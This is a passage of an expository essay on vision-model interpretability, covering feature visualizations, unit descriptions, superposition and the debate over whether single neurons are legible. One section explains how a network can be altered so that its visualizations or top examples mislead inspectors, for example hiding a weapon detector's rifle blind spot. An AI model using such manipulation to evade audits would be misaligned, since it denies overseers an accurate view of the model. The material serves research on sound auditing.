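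A person could score 63% without knowing anything about the unit, by choosing the copy in which the main object was easier to see. Participants who were shown the feature visualizations scored only about four points higher than that. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better.

But the squares were large enough to cover a dog's eye and muzzle together, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures help with finer distinctions, such as whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. The researchers acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limited how precisely they could cover the important part.

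### Other models and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. They chose 84 units at random from each model. People scored about 80% on average when photographs were the explanation. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. The researchers didn't test feature visualizations on the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them for those models.

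None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. In the two models trained like CLIP, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones. The research on CLIP's last convolutional layer may therefore make the rest of the network seem easier to interpret than it is.

People who felt confident were usually more likely to be right when they were shown photographs, but with feature visualizations this was true for at most two models. A reader's confidence about what a synthetic picture shows is therefore not reliable evidence that the reader is right.

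The experiments described so far all used photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. For two models, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained like CLIP, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by using less extreme photographs. They first chose photographs at the 99th percentile, which excite the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Scores fell sharply when people had photographs to help them, and almost to chance when they had feature visualizations. A photograph at the 99th percentile ranks about 12,000th among ImageNet's training photographs, far below the handful on a unit's page, but the unit's response to it is still unusually strong.

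The researchers considered whether the less extreme photographs might trigger different behaviour, which would make the test unfair. They thought this unlikely because the activations formed one smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top. However, a unit could respond strongly to one subject and moderately to another without producing two peaks.

### Making a network show false pictures

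The experiments on people used ordinary networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can alter a network can make its feature visualizations show anything at all. Suppose that unit F detects feathers and unit D detects doughnuts. To make the feather detector look like a doughnut detector, they add four units:

1. Unit E is a small classifier trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. This is an easy task, because the optimization starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph.
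2. Unit B passes on the doughnut activation only if E is 0: B = max(0, D − kE), where k is a large number.
3. Unit C passes on the feather activation only if E is 1: C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)).
4. Unit A adds B and C together and takes the place of the feather detector.

Let k be 100. For a photograph of feathers, F might be 8, D 0 and E 1. B is then 0 and C is 8, so A outputs 8, just as the original feather detector would. For a photograph of a doughnut, with D at 8 and F at 0, both B and C are 0, so A is also 0, as it should be. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C stays at 0 and A equals D, which the optimization can raise only by drawing a doughnut.

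The researchers altered InceptionV1 so that every unit in its last layer produced another unit's picture. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier used to detect synthetic images occasionally mistook a photograph for one. In another version, the units' pictures showed the Mona Lisa.

A second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that have no effect until the activation exceeds the highest level any photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical optimized images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

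An inspector could notice the extra components, so Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) retrained a network's existing weights instead in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. The retraining changed how a unit responds to the kinds of image that occur while its picture is being optimized, but largely preserved its response to photographs. In one demonstration, a weapon detector had learned to treat assault rifles as harmless. After the manipulation, the picture of its rifle feature resembled a penguin, so an auditor who relied on the picture would miss the fault.

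The photographs that activated the rifle feature most strongly were still largely the same, and none of the top 100 showed that kind of penguin. Bareeva and colleagues therefore recommend checking the photographs as well. But photographs can mislead too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change which photographs activated its units most strongly, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. For many units, the new top photographs included goldfish. The feature visualizations barely changed.

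In both cases, comparing the two kinds of picture would have revealed a mismatch. But neither team tried to falsify both kinds at once, and Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that feature visualizations are harder to manipulate. These attacks matter most when a company with something to hide supplies a model for inspection, and much less for a public research model such as InceptionV1.

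### Do synthetic pictures work like photographs in an ordinary network?

The altered network uses one route for photographs and another for synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered network does something similar. They ran feature visualizations of the classes in InceptionV1's last layer through the network and compared the activations in each earlier layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means that a visualization resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

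The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So a feature visualization of a cat activates the "cat" output, but in most layers its activations are no more similar to those from cat photographs than activations from aeroplane photographs are. The researchers concluded that feature visualizations don't explain how a network processes natural images.

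The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A synthetic picture repeats a few patterns and has no ordinary background, so it would produce unusual activations even if it contained the features that matter for the class. The researchers accept that low-level features would differ, but they expected the layers that detect parts of objects to respond similarly. The experiment also tested only pictures of whole classes. A picture of a curve detector in 3b depends on the few layers before it, and tests with drawn curves have confirmed what those pictures suggest.

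Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn from a unit's extremes in principle. They treat a unit as a function that turns an image into an activation. A reader knows the unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, and wants to predict the activation for another image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the unit's range, the gap between its highest and lowest activations. They prove that no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

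Two units can have identical feature visualizations and still behave very differently. For example, both might output 1 for a picture of a dog's head and 0 for a plain grey image, but for nearly every other image the first outputs about 0.1 and the second about 0.9. This problem remains even if the reader knows that the function is a neural network, or that it is convex. It disappears only under very restrictive assumptions, such as that the function is a straight-line function of a single number.

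The theorem is about what the pictures can guarantee, so it doesn't show that trained units usually behave this badly. People predicted responses to extreme photographs better than chance. But the theorem means a good prediction depends on something beyond the pictures, such as experience with similar units. The researchers recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

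### What the strongest examples leave out

Top photographs have a similar limitation, even when nobody has manipulated them. Suppose someone runs a unit on 100,000 photographs and gets these invented results:

| What the photographs show | Number | Activation for each | Share of all activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trumpets | 50 | 20 | 2% |
| Other polished metal | 2,000 | 8 | 28% |
| Wet streets, windows and other reflections | 20,000 | 2 | 70% |
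| Anything else | 77,950 | 0 | 0% |

A unit's page could show ten photographs of trumpets even if trumpets accounted for only 2% of the unit's activation. A reader would call it a trumpet detector, though "shiny surfaces" would be a much better label. Even the photograph at the 99th percentile, which ranks 1,000th, would show some other metal object. This is one possible reason people in the harder test did well on the most extreme photographs and badly on slightly weaker ones.

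The strongest responses still deserve attention. This unit influences the next layer ten times as much in a photograph of a trumpet as in one of a wet street. But the top photographs are not necessarily typical of what the unit does.

This way of judging units is still common. The 2026 paper *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most excite a unit, with heat maps of where the unit responds, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. A person or a model looking at the invented unit's page would take it for a trumpet detector.

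### Showing more of what a unit does

One response is to require several feature visualizations to differ from each other, as for the unit that responds to both cats and cars. It is hard to decide how strict this requirement should be, because settings tuned for InceptionV1 don't work well for other models. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues searched for the strictest requirement at which the synthetic images still excited the unit at least as much as the photograph that excited it most. This rule is sensible for finding strong triggers, but none of the resulting images can show what excites the unit weakly.

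Another approach is to show photographs from the whole range of activations, as the studies of the curve detectors and of CLIP's Donald Trump unit did. For the invented unit, a few photographs from each level would reveal the metal objects and wet streets. But weak activations can be harder to interpret. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which proposes a way to check descriptions of units, cautions that dividing the range into parts can produce ambiguous descriptions at the low end.

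Showing the right part of a photograph also helps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that whole photographs were often uninformative for features in early layers, because such a feature may respond to just one small patch. The paper shows the patches instead.

None of these displays shows what causes a response, so the most direct test is to change the image. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this by building images that contain the proposed concept and checking whether the unit responds as expected. If the invented unit were tested only with pictures of trumpets, its strong responses would seem to confirm the wrong label. A shiny kettle and a matt plastic trumpet would be a better test, because the two explanations predict different responses to them.

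### Newer synthetic pictures

Other researchers have tried to make the synthetic pictures themselves more natural. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image that produces a similar spread of activations to a set of real images, rather than one that raises a unit's activation as far as possible. The real images are photographs of the class when they are picturing a class, and the patches of photographs that most excite the unit when they are picturing a hidden unit.

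To compare two images, the program takes one unit in an earlier layer, sorts its activations at all positions in each image from largest to smallest, and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a unit that detects eyes has activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a real image. A synthetic image covered in eyes might give 9, 9, 9 and 9. The squared differences are 0, 64, 81 and 81, which average 56.5. To reduce that average, the program would remove most of the eyes, whereas maximizing the unit's activation would add more.

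For hidden units, the program also multiplies each activation by its attribution to the unit being studied. Otherwise, a picture of a unit that detects birds' beaks might include grass because many photographs of birds do.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three earlier methods, including the one from 2017, on five classifiers. They report that VITAL's pictures were easier to understand, according to several automatic measures and a study with human participants. Its pictures are often easy to recognize even when they are made from vision transformers, where older methods struggle. All four methods had difficulty with complicated spatial arrangements.

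The drawback of this improvement is that VITAL's picture of a hidden unit depends on the unit's strongest examples. For the invented unit, the program would start from patches of trumpets and produce a convincing trumpet, so the picture would no longer be an independent check on the photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a related concern that the hand-designed constraints in older methods may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes another way to keep the images natural.

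### Automatic descriptions of units

Many researchers now want descriptions in words, which are easier to search and compare than pictures. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a language model and an image generator to look for a description by trial and error:

1. The program starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that excite the unit strongly and five chosen at random.
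2. The language model looks at the descriptions tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one.
3. The image generator makes five pictures that fit the new description.
4. The network processes the pictures, and the unit's average activation becomes the description's score.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader description based on the best three. The program scores this too and returns whichever description has the highest score.

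In one case, the program started with "pool table" and found that the unit responds more strongly to weightlifting. The final step can suggest something more general, such as physical exercise.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of several networks. They used two main kinds of test. The first generates images that fit a description and measures how often they excite the unit more than control images do, with 0.5 expected by chance. The second takes ordinary images, uses a model similar to CLIP to estimate how well each fits the description, and calculates the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations. The results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, were:

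| Method | Generated images (ImageNet) | Correlation (ImageNet) | Generated images (places) | Correlation (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

LINE clearly did best on generated images, which is partly to be expected because it chooses its descriptions by how strongly generated images excite the unit. The correlations were very low for every method, and Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE for the network trained on places. Errors in estimating how well an image fits a description may partly explain the low correlations. The pattern also resembles the results with people, who could recognize extreme examples but predicted weaker responses poorly. LINE's scoring rule may contribute to the problem. It would rank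 "trumpet" above "shiny surface" for the invented unit, because pictures of trumpets have the higher average activation.

The researchers also ran a causal test. They used an image-editing model to remove the described concept from a photograph, then measured how far the unit's activation fell. This test can show that the concept affects the unit's activation, but it can't rule out other influences.

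A description can also depend on which images the researchers happened to use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed methods that choose the best match from a fixed list of concepts. If the measure of a match is how often the unit and the concept agree, meaning that both are present or both are absent, then with probability 1 − δ the error for every concept is at most:

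error ≤ √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

Here m is the number of concepts and n the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ set to 0.05, the error is at most about 0.023. The chosen concept is then at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list.

The bound is much weaker for rare concepts if the method's measure compares activations on images with and without the concept, as the one in LINE's first test does. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, the bound rises to about 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing because the measure only runs from 0 to 1. Lowering the bound back to 0.023 would take about ten million images.

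Agreement is easier to estimate, but it can make a poor description look good. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, a unit is active for 5% of images and a rare concept appears in 0.1%. The unit responds to 90% of the images that contain the concept, and the two agree on about 95% of all images, mostly because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Yet fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept, so a description based on it could score well while leaving nearly all of the unit's activity unexplained.

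The researchers show how uncertain a description is by repeating the search on many random resamples of the images. They then report a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one. A catalogue could use this method to give a unit several candidate labels when the evidence doesn't favour one. The guarantee assumes that the images are a random sample of those the reader cares about, so it wouldn't hold for a unit of CLIP described only from ImageNet photographs.

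## Are single units the right things to catalogue?

Microscope gave every unit its own page, which helps only if units are meaningful parts of a network. The best-known reason to doubt this is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. No ordinary label fits it, and a strong activation could come from a photograph of either a cat or a car.

*Zoom In* described another puzzling case in 2020. The car detector 4c:447 is easy to understand, but in the next layer its signal seemed to spread over units that mostly detect dogs. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues thought the network was storing cars in units it already used for dogs, which they called superposition. This became the leading explanation for polysemantic units. If it is right, a list of units omits some of what the network has learned. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had found the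 car circuit with Olah in 2019, argued that researchers had misread both cases.

### Three features in two units

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three subjects (the numbers are invented):

| Subject of the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
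| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 |

Units in the next layer can recover all three:

cat = max(0, unit 1 − unit 2)

car = max(0, unit 2 − unit 1)

boat = max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1)

For a boat, the formulas give 0 for cat, 0 for car and 1 for boat. But a cat next to a car also sets both units to 1, so the next layer detects a boat and misses the cat and the car. Such mistakes are rare if cats and cars seldom appear together, so superposition works best for uncommon features. The mistakes are also rarer in larger layers, because hundreds of units allow a huge number of combinations that overlap only slightly.

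In a catalogue of this layer, the page for unit 1 would show cats and boats, and the page for unit 2 would show cars and boats, so boats would have no page of their own. A reader might dismiss both units as muddled, although the next layer can distinguish cats, cars and boats.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic reported that some units in the models it had studied each cleanly match a single feature, but that this seems rare in large language models.

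A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, though. The online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes. One is that the features are at right angles to each other but not lined up with the units. For example, in a model with two units, a cat might raise both above their usual level, while a car raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2. Each unit would then respond to both subjects, even though there are only two features. In that case, a catalogue would need different entries but not a larger number of them.

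### Learned directions instead of units

If the meaningful parts of a layer are combinations of units, something has to find the combinations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It learns a list of directions, each a fixed combination of units, and rewrites every activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

reconstruction = constant + sum over directions of (strength × direction)

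Training minimizes this quantity:

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths

The strengths can't be negative. The second term penalizes the autoencoder for using many directions at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The list usually contains many more directions than there are units, so it can include features that have no unit of their own.

Suppose the autoencoder for the two-unit layer has learned the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.71, 0.71) for boats. It can rewrite the vector (1, 1) as one cat plus one car, with a total strength of 2, or as a boat with a strength of 1.41. The penalty increases with total strength, so the autoencoder uses the boat. This is correct for a photograph of a boat but wrong for one of a cat next to a car. The formula doesn't include how later layers use the activations.

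Anthropic (2023) argued for using autoencoders on language models, after concluding that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the early layers of the network that Microscope's users knew best. The autoencoders found curve detectors that fill gaps between the angles covered by individual units, although *Curve Detectors* had stated that the curve units together span all orientations. They also split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings.

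This is good evidence that a list of InceptionV1's units is incomplete, because it concerns a family that researchers had already studied for months. It is weaker evidence for superposition. A curve at an angle between those of two detectors could weakly excite both, and an autoencoder could give this common combination its own entry. The entry would then represent a point on a continuous scale of angles, rather than a separate feature stored in superposition.

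Researchers have since trained much larger autoencoders on newer vision models, including the one that supplied the 32,000 concepts on the map of DINOv2. Researchers choose that number, so it is little evidence of how many features the model has. How useful the entries are also depends on what researchers train the autoencoder on. In CLIP, for example, features learned separately for each attention head gave better protection against misleading text than features learned for whole layers. The usual quality scores can mislead too, since autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can score well.

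Another approach keeps the units but divides their pages. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits a polysemantic unit into several "virtual" units according to which earlier units made it respond. On ResNet models trained on ImageNet, this separated subjects better than methods that use only activations. However, the evaluation used CLIP to determine whether pictures belong together, and CLIP might well treat a cat's face and the front of a car as unrelated even if the unit responds to a shape they share.

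An activation atlas doesn't require a choice between units and learned directions, because each entry is the average of similar activation vectors. In the two-unit example, boats would get their own picture, but it wouldn't show that boats combine units 1 and 2, or that each unit also has another use. Averaging can also produce a false boat, because the average of a cat and a car, (0.5, 0.5), points in the same direction as a boat, (1, 1).

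### Cammarata's case for the units of vision models

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own units are its legible building blocks and that researchers can study them directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He contributed to Microscope and co-wrote *Zoom In*, so he is partly criticizing his own work. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and stands to gain if models turn out to be easy to read. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

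His new explanation is that 4e:55 detects a sharp V that opens outwards, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news report. This shape appears in the faces of cats and foxes, the fronts of cars, and some flames and jets of water. Rounded shapes suppress the unit.

Another Chinese report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), explains why the older pictures were misleading. ImageNet has many photographs of cats and dogs, so an optimized picture can include whiskers and fur that have little to do with what the unit detects. Cammarata's team changed the constraints to keep the optimization closer to the activations that real photographs produce. It also looked at what suppresses each unit most, which the catalogues seldom show.

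A V shape explains the cats, cars, foxes and flames, whereas the label "cat or car" leaves out the foxes and flames. But people who look for a property shared by two subjects often find one. A stricter test would use plain drawings of V shapes, as the curve team did with curves, along with a round-faced cat and a car with a rounded front. If Cammarata is right, the drawings should activate the unit and the rounded cat and car should not.

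He also has a new explanation for the units that seemed to store cars among dogs. 高 reports that the team traced gradients through this circuit and switched off parts of it. The supposed dog units detected things that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. A car seen from the front fits this description, and later layers use the signal to recognize both cars and dogs. ImageNet has far more photographs of dogs than cars, so the optimized pictures of these units showed dogs.

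Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the combination that would recover a hidden car. In the two-unit example, the equivalent would be that no unit in the next layer computes "unit 1 + unit 2 − 1". This objection is strong because storing a feature is useful only if a later layer can retrieve it. He writes that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. His argument removes the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but it doesn't rule out superposition among the network's thousands of other units.

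### Why were InceptionV1's late layers so hard to read?

The early researchers could easily interpret almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look even worse. He reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer units are easily interpretable with a newer architecture and the same size and training data.

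DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which Cammarata compared with a retrained InceptionV1. ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network, but it has residual connections, which let information bypass a block by adding the block's input to its output. 高 writes that the team used the improved feature visualizations to reach the figure for ConvNeXt.

The early researchers used older pictures as well as an older network, so the contrast between "almost none" and 99% reflects both changes. 高 reports that InceptionV1 becomes much easier to interpret with the new tools. Cammarata writes that the original InceptionV1 architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, which suggests that architecture also matters. To separate the two effects, people would have to judge units from both networks with the same tools, without being told which network each unit came from.

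The figure also seems to conflict with the prediction tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which no newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Those tests sampled units from the whole network, while Cammarata's figure is for the last layer, so both results could be correct. But he also describes his newer model as broadly legible throughout, which the same tests could check.

Cammarata trained versions of the newer network that differ in size by a factor of 300. He found that units in the smallest versions cover broader categories. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate units for specific cars. If lack of space caused superposition, the smallest versions should instead have had the most muddled units.

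He took this further with layer 3b of InceptionV1, cutting it from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network. He reports that all ten units were interpretable. One detected curves and loops, replacing the ten original curve detectors, and two detected circular shapes.

The experiment counts against the idea that any shortage of units leads to arbitrary mixtures. But superposition works best for rare features, and 3b mostly detects shapes and textures that appear in many photographs. Reducing the number of units in a later layer, where units detect particular animals and objects, would be a harder test. It would also help to know which classes the smaller network gets wrong, because a network can avoid arbitrary mixtures by failing to learn rare features.

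Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic units to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one subject and spreads to related ones. In his example, a neuron in a language model at first responded to the letters "iy", later to the word "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", although that phrase doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to the paper on CLIP, in which Goh and colleagues suspected that conjoined units, such as the one for Philadelphia and the Philippines, had spread in a similar way.

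After training, a person could invent such a path between almost any two subjects. Stronger evidence comes from saving copies of the network during training and checking whether "diy" appears before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched units grow this way, and that even the hardest to interpret of those he followed in InceptionV1 spread to reasonable, related subjects.

Even if he is right, a page for such a unit could still mislead. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" could not guess the connection without the intermediate examples, and the photographs or texts that activate the unit most strongly might not include them.

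### What have studies of language models found?

Most of the recent measurements are of language models. The neurons in these models are units in a transformer's MLP layers, and they respond to pieces of text. The measurements can't establish what the units of InceptionV1 or CLIP do, but they test the same argument on a much larger scale.

Cammarata's team examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As DeepTech深科技 points out, the two projects used different models, tools and standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress. Cammarata warns that the share also depends on how many weak activations are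 included and what counts as one thing.

Predicting what will activate a neuron is a better test than labelling it. DeepTech深科技 describes an experiment on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which AI agents wrote new texts based on the neurons' descriptions. Of the texts meant to activate a neuron, 76% did so strongly, compared with 11% of similar texts meant not to activate it.

The follow-up by Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than the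 one with similar texts, because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron.

The researchers also switched off neurons and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the reversible damage. A description that does this captures part of what the neuron contributes to the model, whereas a label might fit only the neuron's top examples.

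In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A page of top examples would make this neuron look polysemantic because the subjects seem unrelated, although its effect is the same each time.

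In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This matters for superposition because a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. If it represented both cats and cars, the vector would probably promote both whenever the neuron was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so even an accurate page about one neuron can't explain how the model recalls the fact.

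Two further studies compared neurons with learned directions and other trained tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. This weakens a main reason for training an autoencoder, that explanations in terms of neurons would need too many parts. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than trained classifiers, but better than keyword or similarity searches.

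### Objections to the case for units

Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on MIT Technology Review's coverage. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who had built the CoinRun interface with Cammarata, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

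Hilton's figure and the 90% can both be true, because most neurons can have clear labels without those labels explaining what the neurons compute together. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result about weak activations holds for other models. The study covered 23 models and measured how many neurons each one needs per piece of text to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may simply detect more things, so this doesn't show that their neurons are muddled. It does mean that explaining one prediction through pages about neurons could require hundreds of thousands of pages.

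The study also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective partly because the model sorts the text before they process it. In two such models, sorting the same text with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects language models to compress many features into the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not into the neurons. She argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

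This could also affect how to interpret the comparison of vision models. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so its units have to carry everything from one module to the next. ConvNeXt has one, and its units might be clearer partly because the network can mix features in the residual stream. A catalogue of ConvNeXt's units could then be easy to read and still omit some of what the network represents. Nobody has shown that this happens, but researchers could look in the stream for features that no single unit detects.

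### Measurements that would separate the two views

A higher share of units with plausible labels won't settle the disagreement, because each side can explain the same label differently. The two views make different predictions about the following measurements:

| Measurement | If unrelated features often share units | If most units have one coherent job |
|---|---|---|
| People predict responses to new images, for units and for random combinations of units | Similar scores for both | Much better scores for units |
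| Researchers examine the weights into later units | Many later units recover a feature from a particular mixture | Few later units do |
| Researchers follow a polysemantic unit through training | Unrelated subjects appear without intermediate steps | Related subjects appear in between |
| Researchers replace activations with values predicted from descriptions | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls only a little |

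In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that units in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. Repeating the comparison on InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt with today's pictures would show whether ConvNeXt's units are special or whether better tools make any combination look meaningful. The test should include photographs that excite a unit only moderately, because people's predictions were much worse for these in earlier tests.

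The weights are easiest to examine in InceptionV1's last layer, where each unit's effect on each class is a single number. If a unit responds to two subjects, researchers can check whether it raises the logits of both, and whether other units cancel the increase for the subject that is absent from the image. In the middle layers, they would have to switch units off, as Cammarata's team did for the car circuit, but for a random sample of polysemantic units instead of a famous case.

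Researchers could also compare a catalogue of units with a catalogue of learned directions by replacing activations with predicted values. They would give both catalogues the same number of entries, describe every entry, and measure how accurately the network classifies photographs when its activations come only from the descriptions. Weak activations would count too, so a catalogue couldn't score well if its descriptions fit only the strongest examples.
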